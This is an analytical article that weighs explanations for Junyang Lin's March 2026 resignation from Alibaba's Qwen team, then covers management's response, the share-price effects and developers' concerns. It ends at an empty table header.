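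Lin announced on X that he was stepping down and, as Caixin noted, gave no further explanation. He wrote a little more on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. A Caixin timeline mentions a post called "A Toast to Myself" from around the day he resigned. On 7 March, his last day, he wrote that he could only do this much for Qwen. According to DoNews, he added that he had done his utmost for the team, Alibaba Cloud and the whole group, and he encouraged his successors. The message sounds tired or frustrated, but someone leaving for a better opportunity might have written much the same.

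Not long afterwards he posted that he really needed a rest, perhaps because so many people were contacting him, according to *今年最火90后* (2026), an article from the Chinese investment news site 投资界.

On 26 March Lin published his first long essay since leaving, "From Reasoning Thinking to Agentic Thinking", about the next stage of AI. An introduction to a copy on the Chinese portal NetEase noted that he had not discussed his reasons for leaving or the rumours about his next job. According to Yangyuan Chen (2026), in *腾讯跟投阿里千问前负责人*, Lin argued in the essay that developers should train a model and its environment as one system. Someone who believes that would probably dislike splitting the people who build the parts into separate teams, but Lin didn't make that connection himself.

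When Lin announced his company in August, he talked about its name and research. He did not answer a request for comment that Bloomberg sent him on X, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix. He doesn't seem to have given an interview about his resignation since then.

### A smaller job

LatePost, which broke much of the story, reported that the reorganisation had reduced what Lin managed. It said his decision to resign "likely has something to do with" this, in Geopolitechs' translation.

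The plan contradicted what Lin had advocated over the previous year. Zimubang, a Chinese technology outlet, wrote in September that Lin thought splitting the team would slow its work and make communication harder, and that he then resigned. The article gives no source for this, so it may just restate the reports from March. Caixin's profile also attributes the break to disagreements about strategy and the structure of the lab.

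Lin's role had been growing until then. In October 2025 he announced a new robotics team within Qwen, according to Taibo, and in January he took over coding when Hui left. He had also recently become Alibaba's youngest P10, so a sudden reduction in his role would have been a sharp reversal.

However, nobody has reported which job Alibaba wanted Lin to do under the new structure. It could still have been an important one, such as running pre-training for the whole lab. BestHub, a technology site, claims that Lin walked out of a meeting about the split on the afternoon of 3 March. It names no source, and none of the newsrooms with their own sources reported this, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

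### The researcher from DeepMind

Lin may also have objected to the hiring of Hao Zhou, who was expected to take over post-training and report directly to Jingren Zhou. Recode China AI reported that Hao Zhou's arrival created tension. An insider told Lu that it added another leader at Lin's level, which intensified competition inside the lab. Willison guessed that the hire had triggered Lin's resignation.

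Lin had already worked alongside one such rival, Steven Hoi, who had reported to the same boss since September 2025, and Lin had stayed. But Hoi ran a separate team, while Hao Zhou would take over part of Lin's.

People close to Lin told LatePost that he thought leaders should keep their egos small and recruit people better than themselves. Friends tend to be generous, but if their description is accurate, he probably didn't mind a talented newcomer joining. He is more likely to have minded that his boss chose the newcomer and that Lin would not be in charge of him.

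Alibaba's hiring of Hao Zhou may have pushed Bowen Yu out and weakened Lin, if Yu had not already decided to leave. If he had, the lab needed a new head of post-training and the hire was fairly routine. Zhou was at Alibaba by January, but there is no published account of when Yu decided.

### Too few people and chips

According to Cheng, ByteDance's Seed had close to 2,000 people, while the core Qwen team had slightly more than 100.

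That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Seed is ByteDance's whole model-building division. Alibaba's closest equivalent is Tongyi Lab, which had a few hundred people. If the lab had 400, the ratio would be five to one. That would still be a big disadvantage for a company trying to compete in every kind of model. The Qwen team had also released more than 400 open models since 2023, or about four for each member of the core team. Many of these were different sizes or versions of the same model.

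Before the resignation, several Qwen insiders told 36Kr that a lack of computing power and infrastructure support was slowing their work. This is fairly good evidence of a real shortage, because they weren't yet trying to explain why Lin had left. On 4 March employees asked why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Qwen couldn't get enough, and Jingren Zhou accepted that resources were tight.

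Alibaba Cloud had a financial incentive to put customers first. Renting GPUs to a start-up earns money right away, while giving them to Qwen might produce a better model several months later. If that model is free, customers can run it on another company's computers. According to 36Kr, some of the start-ups were building large models themselves, so Alibaba could have been renting GPUs to Qwen's competitors while its own researchers waited.

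Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had pledged more than $53 billion for infrastructure and AI, according to NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down*, a republished Bloomberg report. Given that pledge, it would be understandable if the team attributed its shortage to Alibaba's priorities, even though export controls also made chips hard to get.

But Lin had put up with the GPU shortage for years, so it can explain his resignation in March 2026 only if something made it worse or made him lose hope that it would improve. Recode China AI suggested that he would have had access to fewer GPUs as the head of one part of a divided team, and that the growing Qwen app would take computing power away from research. Both predictions are reasonable, but they don't show what Lin expected.

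### Free models and revenue

In April, the Financial Times published the most direct account of commercial pressure. Several people familiar with the matter told the paper that there were worries inside Alibaba about how it would make money from its open models. These worries grew as investors became less interested in benchmark scores and more interested in revenue.

According to the paper, senior managers put increasing pressure on Lin over the resources used to train open models. The pressure was greatest after MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot released models around the Lunar New Year that were better than Qwen at coding, a fast-growing source of demand. The paper also quoted a complaint that Lin's team was too focused on benchmark rankings and open source.

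Managers had some reason to worry. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, had 49.2% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, while Alibaba Cloud had 27%, according to figures Lu cited from the research firm IDC. Free models were supposed to attract customers to Alibaba's cloud, but ByteDance led with closed ones. Still, Alibaba's share might have been even smaller without Qwen, and Lin wasn't responsible for selling cloud services.

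Lu also reported that the five most used models on OpenRouter in the week of 16 to 22 February included models from MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, but none from Qwen. This is a poor test of Qwen3.5, because developers had barely had time to switch to its flagship, which came out on 16 February.

Recode China AI argued that success had raised expectations of Lin's team. It guessed that executives had once been happy with downloads and derivative models, but said they now wanted Qwen to help Alibaba win business customers and app users. The newsletter also quoted Yangqing Jia, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, who thought it would be unusual if Alibaba had no friction between open source and business, though he called this "pure speculation".

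Later coverage put more emphasis on the dispute over open models. Phoenix, drawing on Bloomberg, wrote in August that Lin's departure was connected with open source and that some people at Alibaba had doubted the strategy around the time he left. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) also described Alibaba's commitment to open weights as uncertain at that point.

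Alibaba kept releasing open models, which is the main problem with this explanation. In his letter of 5 March, Wu promised to continue the strategy, CnTechPost reported. His promise is weak evidence because it came two days after the resignation, but Alibaba later let developers customise Qwen3.8-Max, its largest and most capable model so far. A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that the company saw free models as a way to sell computing power.

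A dispute over how many people and GPUs to devote to free models is a more plausible reason for Lin's resignation than a decision by Alibaba to close Qwen. The team was so small that an engineer preparing another free model for laptops was not available to improve the flagship model's coding ability.

### Complaints about Qwen3.5, and outside offers

LatePost's report that some executives considered Qwen3.5 "half-finished" suggests that Lin had lost some support above him. The Financial Times' account of the coding gap makes this more believable. But Alibaba can't have hired Hao Zhou because of disappointment with Qwen3.5, since he arrived in January, before the model came out. At most, that disappointment made the reorganisation harder for Lin to resist. Lu's insider also counted the release in Lin's favour.

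Recode China AI mentioned Lin's January estimate of China's chances in AI as another possible source of friction. The newsletter said that people at Alibaba would have noticed the estimate and that the publicity may have made his position less comfortable, but that the remark was probably not a direct cause of his exit.

Lin had other options. LatePost reported that several investors and large companies had already been in touch with him, some offering him jobs and others wanting him to start a company. An AI executive at ByteDance told 36Kr that Lin was worth at least $100 million. Taibo reported speculation under Lin's X post that Elon Musk had made him an offer, but this seems to have been based only on their brief exchange about the small models.

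Other senior people had been leaving Tongyi Lab well before this reorganisation. Taibo lists Zhijie Yan, head of speech, who left in February 2025; Liefeng Bo, head of applied vision, who left that April; and Fei Huang, head of language processing, whose resignation became public in December. Yan went to JD, another online retailer, and Bo reportedly went to Tencent. Lin's dispute with management can't explain all of these departures. Competition for researchers, or a longer-lasting problem at the lab, probably mattered too.

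No one has reported that Lin had accepted an offer when he resigned. He founded his company in May, about two months after he left, according to Yangyuan Chen. That gap makes it less likely that he had a detailed plan in March, although founders often talk to investors long before they register a company. Outside interest probably made it easier for him to leave a job he had come to dislike.

### Did Alibaba push him out?

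The claim that Lin was forced out comes mainly from Cheng Chen, a Qwen contributor who wrote to him on X, "I know leaving wasn't your choice" (quoted in Logdew's *Qwen's Core Team Exodus*, 2026). Chen had worked with Lin on the launch of the small models just before the resignation, and so may have known what had happened. But Chen gave no details, and the remark could mean either that Alibaba had told Lin to go or that it had left him with no job he could accept.

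According to Cheng, 36Kr looked into the rumours and confirmed that Lin had submitted his resignation on 3 March. LatePost reported that the decision surprised Alibaba. Neither report fully settles whether Lin left voluntarily, because companies often let people resign instead of dismissing them, and a company that had forced out a popular researcher would have good reason to act surprised.

Alibaba's behaviour afterwards is better evidence. A company that plans to remove the head of an important team usually has a successor and an announcement ready. Alibaba had to call an emergency meeting, Jingren Zhou filled in, and Dayiheng Liu did not appear in public as the new head until September. Senior managers were also still discussing the details with Lin on 4 March. (An AI-generated timeline on Caixin's page has him completing the formalities by 3 March, but 36Kr's reporting from the time is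 more reliable.)

Still, there were limits to what Alibaba would do to keep him. Recode China AI reported that the company's head of personnel ruled out making an exception for him. According to LatePost, the company believed the organisation's needs came before any individual's preferences. Lin most likely chose to resign, but his managers had decided to reduce his role, so Chen may have been right in that limited sense.

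### Alibaba's explanation

Alibaba's managers called the reorganisation an expansion and said it had nothing to do with internal politics. They admitted they had communicated it badly. Alibaba also denied that the model team had commercial targets.

Much of this is compatible with what the insiders said. Suppose a lab replaces one team of 100 people with four teams of 50. Twice as many people now work on its models, but if the old manager gets one of the new teams, he manages half as many people as before. Both sides could be honest if Alibaba described such a change as an expansion and Lin saw it as a demotion.

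Employees who spoke to 36Kr agreed that poor communication had added to the tension. But it probably does not fully explain Lin's resignation, because presenting the plan more clearly would not have brought it closer to what he wanted.

The denial of commercial targets doesn't contradict the Financial Times either, since senior managers can complain about the cost of free models without setting a formal target. Whether there was a political fight depends largely on what counts as one. Several teams at Tongyi Lab were competing for the same work, and their leaders reported to the same person. Employees might disagree about whether that was politics or ordinary management.

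### Which explanations are best supported?

There is much more evidence that these problems existed than that any of them made Lin leave. The table separates the two.

| Explanation | Who reported the underlying problem or event | Who linked it to Lin's exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation and a smaller role | LatePost, 36Kr, Caixin | LatePost, Caixin, Zhang |
| Hao Zhou's arrival | LatePost, 36Kr | Recode China AI, Lu |
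| Shortage of people and compute | 36Kr | Recode China AI |
| Pressure over open models and revenue | LatePost, Financial Times | Recode China AI, Phoenix |
| Complaints about Qwen3.5 | LatePost | Nobody directly |
| Outside offers | LatePost | Nobody directly |

The reorganisation is the explanation with the broadest support. LatePost, 36Kr and Caixin all had their own sources, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. The English articles that relied on LatePost, such as those by TechNode and City News Service, add little evidence.

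Commercial pressure is the second best-supported explanation. The Financial Times had its own sources and added details missing from LatePost's report. Other coverage, such as CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* (2026), mentioned the balance between open models and revenue only as background. The account of an internal race with Hoi comes from one insider, and the claim that Lin was forced out rests mainly on one post.

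Most of these explanations could be true together. Alibaba wanted more revenue from AI and had few researchers, so executives may have become less patient with free models and decided to share staff between teams. Lin would then have lost authority at a time when other companies and investors wanted him. This sequence is plausible, but no single source has reported all of it.

The timing also supports the reorganisation as the reason Lin resigned, because the plan was recent and the older complaints about compute and revenue don't explain why he left that week. But he resigned the day after the last of the Qwen3.5 models came out, so he may have decided earlier and waited to finish the release. He was still recruiting in late February, which is slight evidence against an earlier decision, although a manager hiding his plan to leave would probably keep recruiting.

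The best new evidence would be what Alibaba offered Lin in the talks on 4 March. If it offered to keep his team together and he still left, the reorganisation was probably not the main reason. If it offered him more GPUs but insisted on the split, and he refused, the shortage of compute would look much less important. The date he first discussed a company with investors would also help, because serious talks in January or February would make outside offers a stronger explanation than they now appear.

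## How did Alibaba's management respond in the first week?

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, met the Qwen team about 13 hours after Lin announced his resignation. On 5 March Wu wrote to staff, promising more research spending, more hiring and continued open releases. The same day, the company denied that the team had resigned collectively. But managers gave no figures for the new resources, and they didn't withdraw the plan to split the team.

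### The emergency meeting

Tongyi Lab held the meeting on 4 March, at about 13:00 according to Geopolitechs' translation of 36Kr's report, or around noon according to Cheng's version. Qwen's researchers attended, along with staff from the lab's other teams and several Alibaba executives. Wu, Jingren Zhou and Fang Jiang, who ran personnel for the whole group, answered questions. Neither version mentions Lin or Hao Zhou attending.

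Dayiheng Liu spoke for the Qwen members. He led reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training and was also Hao Zhou's speciality at Google, so the reorganisation could easily have affected his own job. 36Kr reported these answers:

| Subject | What managers answered | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the team | This was an expansion, had nothing to do with internal politics and would need more resources | Whether the split would go ahead as planned, and when |
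| Hao Zhou's arrival | New people inevitably change how a team is arranged | What his job would be |
| Direction of the models | Qwen's foundation model was the whole group's top priority | Which models would come first |
| Computing power and hiring quotas | Resources were tight, and broader planning was under way | How many GPUs or people the team would get |
| Lin's next move | Nothing definite | Whether he might stay |

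The clearest answers were admissions. Jiang, for example, said the company might not have handled the change properly. She promised more talent and more resources, but gave no number or date for either.

Jingren Zhou gave an especially weak answer when asked why outside customers could get computing power more easily than Qwen could, citing "historical reasons". He might have meant long contracts with customers, in which case the shortage would ease only as those contracts ended. Or he might have meant budgets that Alibaba had set when Qwen was smaller, which Wu could have changed quickly. Staff couldn't tell from his answer whether to expect more GPUs in a month or a year.

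Geopolitechs' account of the meeting opens with the line "I should have known about this earlier," which appears to be Wu's. It isn't clear whether "this" refers to the shortage, the reorganisation or Lin's unhappiness. Only Jingren Zhou stood between Wu and Lin in the hierarchy, so news of any of the three had to pass through only one person to reach Wu.

Harsher accounts of the meeting also circulated. *A major shakeup of core talent at Alibaba raises the question* (Amelia and Denise, 2026), a commentary reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, quoted several leaked remarks without naming a source. In this account, a personnel manager told staff that the company couldn't put anyone on a pedestal or keep someone at any cost. Managers also said that 100 people were definitely not enough for such an ambitious project, and that they had needed to figure out where Hao Zhou would be most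 effective.

The commentary is unreliable on other points. For example, it dates Binyuan Hui's resignation to a few hours after Lin's, but Hui had left in January. Still, the pedestal remark resembles Recode China AI's report that the head of personnel ruled out an exception for Lin, though both may come from the same leak. The remark about Hao Zhou is plausible too. If Alibaba hired him first and looked for the right position later, that would explain why 36Kr found his role still under discussion two months after he arrived.

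### Wu's letter of 5 March

Wu addressed his letter to the staff of Tongyi Lab, and Alibaba later made it public, according to Parameter, a finance site. He accepted Lin's resignation and thanked him for his work. If senior managers were trying to keep Lin when they spoke to him on 4 March, they had given up by the next day.

"In technology, standing still means falling behind," Wu wrote, in the translation that The Decoder took from The Information. He called foundation models a core strategic priority. These are the large general-purpose models on which a company builds its other AI products. He promised that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy, invest more in AI research and development, and try harder to recruit top researchers.

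The first promise mattered most to outside developers, but it didn't commit Alibaba to releasing models of any particular size or quality. Lu quoted Wu as saying that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy", and that strategy had never meant releasing every model. Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max closed while releasing hundreds of other models openly. It could therefore hold back its best model, release a few small ones and still claim to have kept its word. Alibaba did continue to release open models after March.

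The promise of more money was also hard to test. Wu hadn't disclosed any investment figures, as Parameter noted in an article that misdates the departures to 2025. Alibaba's AI spending was already rising, so the company could spend more on research without giving the Qwen team more than it had planned before Lin left.

### What could the task force do?

Wu also announced the Foundation Model Task Force, with himself and two others in charge. Pan and Chen said the other two were Jingren Zhou and Zeming Wu, the group's chief technology officer, but Li said they were Zhou and Fan Yu.

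Fan Yu is the nickname Zeming Wu uses at Alibaba, where many employees have one. Wu's letter probably used the nickname, and China Daily kept it. Zeming Wu became chief technology officer in the same reshuffle that made Jiang chief people officer. Alibaba's news site, Alizila, covered the reshuffle in *Alibaba’s Wu Zeming Steps Into CTO Role*.

Alibaba created the task force to bring resources from the whole company to model development. Executives had told staff the day before that Alibaba would coordinate both the models and their infrastructure at group level, and the task force formalized that promise. Li's translation, "support group", is probably more accurate than "task force", because Tongyi Lab would still build the models and the three executives would help it get what it needed.

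Suppose Qwen needs 2,000 GPUs for a 60-day training run and the lab can spare only 1,200. Zeming Wu might find another 300 in the shopping business, which uses GPUs to recommend products. The remaining 500 could come from Alibaba Cloud, which had planned to rent them to customers. At an invented price of $2 per GPU per hour, the cloud business would give up about $1.4 million in revenue (500 GPUs × $2 × 24 hours × 60 days). Its sales managers would have good reason to object, but Eddie Wu could overrule them because he ran both the cloud business and the group.

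But he could have done that before 5 March. He already had authority over all the units involved, so the task force doesn't seem to have given him any new power. It could, however, give Qwen his regular attention. If the lab could bring a shortage straight to the three of them, it might get an answer in days instead of waiting for the next annual budget.

The Qwen team had grown with few interruptions, and three of Alibaba's most senior executives were now coordinating support for its work. Researchers who wanted more GPUs would probably have welcomed their involvement, but it gave those who wanted to choose their own projects more reason to worry.

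The published accounts of the letter don't mention a budget, target or end date for the task force, or a seat on it for anyone from the Qwen team below Jingren Zhou. A guaranteed share of Alibaba's GPUs would have been the most useful detail, since employees could have checked whether they were getting it.

### The denial

By Thursday evening, people online were claiming that Qwen's core team had resigned together and that Alibaba was retreating from open source. Alibaba denied both claims that day, according to the China Daily article *Sources* (Cheng, 2026). The company said the team was stable and that all Qwen products and services were running normally. In the version of the denial that Yicai (2026) carried on Friday, Alibaba also invited top AI researchers from around the world to join.

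Alibaba also told China Daily that it had never assessed the model team on commercial measures such as daily active users (Li, 2026, *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*). It described Qwen's goal as pushing the limits of model intelligence and eventually reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The part about daily users is easy to believe, because Lin's team didn't run the Qwen app. A more natural commercial measure for a model team inside a cloud company would be revenue from paid access to the models, or the number of tokens paying customers used. Alibaba didn't mention either, though its phrase "such as" arguably covers them.

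Unnamed sources spoke more frankly to China Daily about Lin's exit than the company did in public. One Alibaba insider said that Qwen had grown from a model project into a strategic priority for the whole group, and that Lin's responsibilities had changed as a result. Another source said Lin resigned after refusing to accept the change.

These sources clearly gave a version that suited Alibaba, since they presented the change as a side effect of Qwen's success. But they agreed with LatePost, whose report was much less flattering, that the change in Lin's role led to his resignation. They also implied that Alibaba had offered him a position in the new structure, but didn't say what the position was.

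### Who ran Qwen in the meantime?

Wu's letter didn't name a successor to Lin. Jingren Zhou stayed on as head of Tongyi Lab, and LatePost later reported that he was also acting head of Qwen. CnTechPost reported that Zhou would temporarily take over Tongyi Lab, but he already ran it.

That gave Zhou a lot to do on top of the task force and his existing jobs at Alibaba Cloud and the lab. He could now present Qwen's requests to Wu without Lin in between. But he had to weigh them against the needs of the lab's other teams and the cloud business, and he had much less time than Lin had had for the details of any one model.

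Liu presumably handled many of those details. According to LatePost, he was running pre-training that month and covering post-training and coding, so he was responsible for much of the work that Lin, Yu and Hui had supervised. He had spoken for the employees at the 4 March meeting, and management evidently didn't hold his questions against him. It also had few other people who knew the models so well and whom the team already trusted to speak for it.

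The date Hao Zhou took over post-training is less clear. Caixin reported on 10 March that he had assumed Yu's responsibilities, so Liu may have covered that job for only a few days. On 16 March, Alibaba put its AI units into a new business group called Alibaba Token Hub.

### Which complaints did Alibaba address?

Staff got the most encouraging answer on hiring. At the meeting, Jiang promised more people, and Wu and the company's public statement both repeated that Alibaba wanted top researchers. But employees had complained about limits on how many people each team could hire, and nobody announced that Qwen's limit would rise. Alibaba talked mainly about recruiting senior people from outside, which might give teams new managers rather than the extra engineers they had asked for. The China Daily insider said this recruitment was part of the reason for changing Lin's role.

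The task force was a reasonable answer to who should divide computing power between Qwen and Alibaba's other businesses, but it left open how much Qwen would get. The company's statement about AGI was more reassuring for employees who worried about the direction of the models. Some had told 36Kr that Alibaba's fast-changing AI strategy no longer matched the model team's priorities, and AGI is a goal far removed from quarterly sales. But it is also too distant a goal to determine whether next month's GPUs should go to a new open model or to the Qwen app.

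Management offered the least on the reorganisation. Jiang apologised for how the company had communicated the plan but defended the plan itself. Her response wouldn't satisfy anyone who agreed with Lin that pre-training and post-training belonged together.

Alibaba could have paused the split without any new money or chips, giving Liu and his colleagues time to argue for a different structure, but there is no report that it offered to. It would be unfair to expect a detailed budget within two days of an unexpected resignation, since moving thousands of GPUs takes planning and Alibaba may not have wanted to publish figures that competitors could read.

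## How did investors and developers react?

Alibaba's shares fell about 4% in Hong Kong on the afternoon after Lin's announcement, but the whole market was falling that day. Two weeks later, the shares had recovered most of their loss relative to the market. Developers outside China were more concerned than investors. They worried about losing the small free models that Qwen was unusually good at making, and one newsletter expected Alibaba to invest less in open models generally.

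### The shares on 4 March

Lin posted on X about eight hours after the Hong Kong market had closed, so traders there first responded on the morning of 4 March. At 09:26, Wallstreetcn's *The Hang Seng Index opened down 1.16%* (2026) reported that Alibaba was down over 2%. The Hang Seng is Hong Kong's main share index. By the afternoon Alibaba was down 4% and the market 2.8%, according to Pan and Chen, who attributed the market's fall to fears about the Iran war.

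Other reports gave bigger falls. ABC.AZ (2026), an Azerbaijani news site, reported that Alibaba was down 5.1% at HK$127.90 and the index was down almost 3%, in an item timestamped 15:44 Hong Kong time. The Bloomberg story on NDTV said Alibaba fell "as much as 4.5%". Coinlive, a cryptocurrency site and the weakest of these sources, reported a fall of as much as 5.3% and called it the largest since October. These figures can all be right, because the price moved during the day.

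The index recovered slightly and closed down 2.0% (Husna, 2026, *Hang Seng Pares Gains at Close*). In New York, Alibaba's shares were down more than 2% at $129.70 before trading opened on 5 March (GMT8 Press, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited Sponsored ADR(BABA.US) dropped more than 2%*), which implies a close of about $133 on 4 March.

### How much of the fall was about Lin?

The simplest estimate subtracts the market's fall from Alibaba's. On Wednesday afternoon that leaves 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 percentage points, or about $3.9 billion of the $323.71 billion market value Haider gave. With ABC.AZ's figures the difference is a little over two points, or about $7 billion, so the estimate nearly doubles depending on when the falls are measured.

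Even the smaller number doesn't measure how much market value Alibaba lost because Lin left, since the subtraction assumes that Alibaba's shares normally move exactly as much as the market. Investors call the usual ratio between the two moves a share's beta, and Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (HKG:9988)* lists Alibaba's as 0.44. At that ratio, a 2.8% fall in the market would normally lower Alibaba's shares by only 1.2%, which leaves 2.8 points, or about $9 billion, to explain.

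But beta depends on the period and index used to calculate it, and a recent fall in Alibaba's shares implied a very different figure. On 6 February, Alibaba fell 2.88% while the Hang Seng fell 1.21%, according to The Standard's *HK stocks drop ending three day winning streak*. If Alibaba had fallen in the same proportion on 4 March, it would have lost 6.7%, so by that measure it did better than expected. The gap between Alibaba and the index was also wider on 6 February, at 1.7 percentage points, when Lin was still at Qwen.

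Other technology shares fell too. Baidu and the chipmaker SMIC both opened down over 2%, about the same as Alibaba. MiniMax, one of Qwen's competitors, ended the day down 9.6%. If investors had mainly been worried about Qwen, they should have expected MiniMax to benefit somewhat. Husna also mentions official figures showing that Chinese manufacturing shrank for a second month because of weak demand at home, which is bad news for Alibaba because it makes most of its money from shopping.

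Lin's resignation probably hurt Alibaba's share price somewhat, since the stock's fall widened during a day when the news was spreading. But we can't separate the effect of his resignation from everything else using one day's prices, and the plausible loss in market value ranges from nothing to about $9 billion.

### The weeks before and after

The closing prices below show how the 4 March move compares with those on other days. The 3 March price is calculated from ABC.AZ's figures, and the 19 March price from the next day's change reported in AASTOCKS's *HSI Closes Down 223 Pts as BABA/ XIAOMI Subtract*.

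| Close | Alibaba | Hang Seng Index | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | HK$155.00 | 26,559 | – |
| 3 March | About HK$134.80 | 25,767 | Last close before Lin's post |
| 5 March | HK$126.30 | 25,321 | Alibaba confirmed his departure |
| 6 March | HK$130.70 | – | – |
| 19 March | HK$132.00 | 25,500 | Last close before quarterly results |
| 20 March | HK$123.70 | 25,277 | First close after the results |

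Alibaba's shares were already falling, losing 13% between 6 February and 3 March while the index lost 3%. In New York they closed at $144.11 on 27 February, down 2.66% on the day, according to Trendlyne.

The best evidence for a serious "Lin effect" is the close on 5 March, when Alibaba was 6.3% below its price before the post and the index was 1.7% below. That gap of about 4.5 percentage points would be worth almost $15 billion. However, China had just announced its lowest growth target in decades, and a Barron's headline listed by Stock Analysis linked the target to falls in Alibaba and other Chinese shares.

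The gap also didn't last. Alibaba's shares rose 3.5% on 6 March, and by 19 March they were 2.1% below their price before the post, while the index was down 1.0%. Good news in those two weeks could have hidden some lasting damage, but the share price shows little sign of it.

Investors reacted much more strongly to the quarterly results. Profit, excluding certain items, fell 67% from a year earlier because of heavy spending on rapid delivery, and revenue was 5 billion yuan below what analysts expected, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Profit Plunges 67% as Costly Delivery Push Hits Margins* (2026). The shares fell 6.3% the next day, while the index fell 0.9%. Alibaba trailed the index by 5.4 points, more than four times the 1.2-point gap on the afternoon of 4 March.

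Analysts seem to have had similar priorities. On 16 March, Morgan Stanley kept its January 12-month price target of $180, according to *Alibaba Group Holdings Ltd ADR (BABA)*. Jefferies lowered its target from $225 to $212 after the results, according to a headline carried by Tiger Brokers. Analysts are often slow to change their targets, so this is only modest evidence. But it makes sense that investors cared more about delivery costs, which were immediately reducing profits, than about losing a researcher whose models' earnings nobody outside Alibaba could measure.

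Alibaba's share price was again hard to interpret on 11 June, when the company replaced the head of DingTalk, its workplace messaging app. Securities Times' *钉钉换帅，阿里巴巴股价跌超5%* (2026) reported the replacement and a fall of over 5% in the same headline. Hong Kong's technology index fell more than 2% that morning, so part of this fall, too, was unrelated to the change of leadership.

By 22 October Alibaba's New York share price was $101.52, according to Value Research's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited*, about 30% below its level at the end of February. There was so much other news in those eight months that the decline is not good evidence of how investors viewed the departures.

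### What did developers fear losing?

Developers reacted immediately, mostly with sadness. Recode China AI reported that hundreds of people in AI replied to Lin's post with thanks and good wishes. Cheng reported that Yuchen Jin, founder and chief technology officer of Hyperbolic Labs, wrote "End of an era" on X. Members of the Qwen team were posting their own tributes and protests at the same time, which must have made the situation look worse to outsiders.

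Willison hoped that Qwen3.5 wouldn't be the team's "swan song" and said it would be "a real tragedy" if the team disbanded, because it kept finding ways to get good results from smaller and smaller models. One of his examples was the 2-billion-parameter model, which can reason and understand images and compresses to as little as 1.27 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap laptop.

Qwen's small models would also have been the hardest to replace. Developers who wanted a large open model in March 2026 could choose one from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax, but below 10 billion parameters, no competitor came close to Qwen's 9B model. People whose hardware could only run small models therefore had more to lose than companies with many GPUs.

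Developers could keep the Qwen models they had already downloaded, but they worried about the next version. Without a suitable one, a company that had built its product on Qwen would have to stay with an ageing model or move to another model family and repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

Willison didn't think the outcome was settled. He took the chief executive's presence at the emergency meeting as a sign that Alibaba understood how serious the resignations were and might keep some of the researchers. He was also excited to see what they would do if they started something new or joined another lab. For developers who care about open models, a departure isn't necessarily a loss if the researcher keeps releasing models elsewhere.

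Recode China AI raised concerns about other Chinese labs as well as Qwen. It described Lin as the face of China's open-source AI movement and argued that other Chinese labs follow Alibaba's lead. It pointed out that almost every major American lab had moved towards closed models under pressure to earn back its spending, and expected Chinese labs to face the same choice.

According to the newsletter, DeepSeek was the strongest check on such a retreat. If DeepSeek gives away a good model, a weaker lab has little to gain by charging for a worse one. I find this convincing for large models but less reassuring for small ones, because DeepSeek is best known for very large models and could stay completely open without replacing the small models Willison was afraid of losing.

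Yangqing Jia, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, compared the news to earlier attempts to build businesses on open-source software. He cited Databricks and Redis Labs as successes and RethinkDB as a warning. Developers loved RethinkDB's technically strong database, but the company shut down in 2016. Alibaba, unlike RethinkDB, can afford to fund Qwen for years without a profit. The more realistic danger was that Alibaba would keep Qwen going but move its best people and chips to something else.

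Competitors had more reason to be pleased. The ByteDance executive who valued Lin at $100 million or more was describing him as worth hiring, though Cheng cautions that the figure was a personal opinion. About a week later, Bowen Yu was on ByteDance's staff.

### What did people predict?

Most reactions expressed regret, but a few included predictions, none with a probability or a deadline. The last column of the table lists a possible way to check each prediction.

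| Prediction or fear | Who expressed it | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen is delayed by at least six months to a year if the group really leaves | An investor quoted by Cheng | Qwen falls six to 12 months further behind its competitors by about March 2027 |
| Alibaba doesn't switch to closed models immediately | Recode China AI | New open-weight Qwen models keep appearing through 2026 |
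| Alibaba "almost certainly" invests less in open source | Recode China AI | Fewer or weaker open releases, or stricter licences, than in the year before March 2026 |
| More people may leave | Recode China AI | Other senior Qwen researchers go after the first week of March |
| Other Chinese labs take their cue from Alibaba, with DeepSeek as a check | Recode China AI | If Alibaba cuts back, others do too, but less so while DeepSeek stays open |
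| Qwen3.5 is the team's swan song | Willison, as a fear | No strong open series follows it |

The investor's estimate is the most precise, but it is conditional, and "this group" in the condition could mean the three researchers whose departures were in the news or a much larger part of the team. Lin, Yu and Kaixin Li did leave, but most of the core team appears to have stayed, so the investor could reasonably say the condition was never met. Cheng doesn't identify the investor, who may have had money in a competitor.

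Nobody can observe when Qwen's next models would have come out if Lin had stayed, so the best substitute for measuring a delay is how far Qwen trails other labs. If Qwen started seven months behind American labs, the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI had measured, a delay of six to 12 months would put it 13 to 19 months behind, provided American progress continued at the same speed. If other Chinese labs fell back just as far, chips would be a better explanation than the loss of Lin.

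Release dates are a weaker test, especially in the first few months. A large model takes months to prepare and train, so Lin's team had probably started work on some of the models released in the spring. Alibaba could also keep to its schedule by releasing smaller improvements under new version numbers. The first model whose pre-training began after March would be much better evidence.

It may never be possible to check Recode China AI's prediction about investment conclusively, because Alibaba doesn't publish how many people or GPUs it assigns to open models. The number of releases is a poor measure of investment, since one training run can produce several sizes and compressed versions. Better evidence would be whether Alibaba releases the weights of its best model, and how long outside developers have to wait for them.

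## Who has run Qwen since March 2026?

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has directly run the division that builds Qwen since 8 June 2026. Dayiheng Liu, who spoke for the team at the emergency meeting in March, emerged as head of the Qwen language models in September. Jingren Zhou, Lin's former boss, kept control of the models through two reorganisations in the spring but lost it in the third.

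| From | Who ran the unit that builds the models | Who led Qwen |
|---|---|---|
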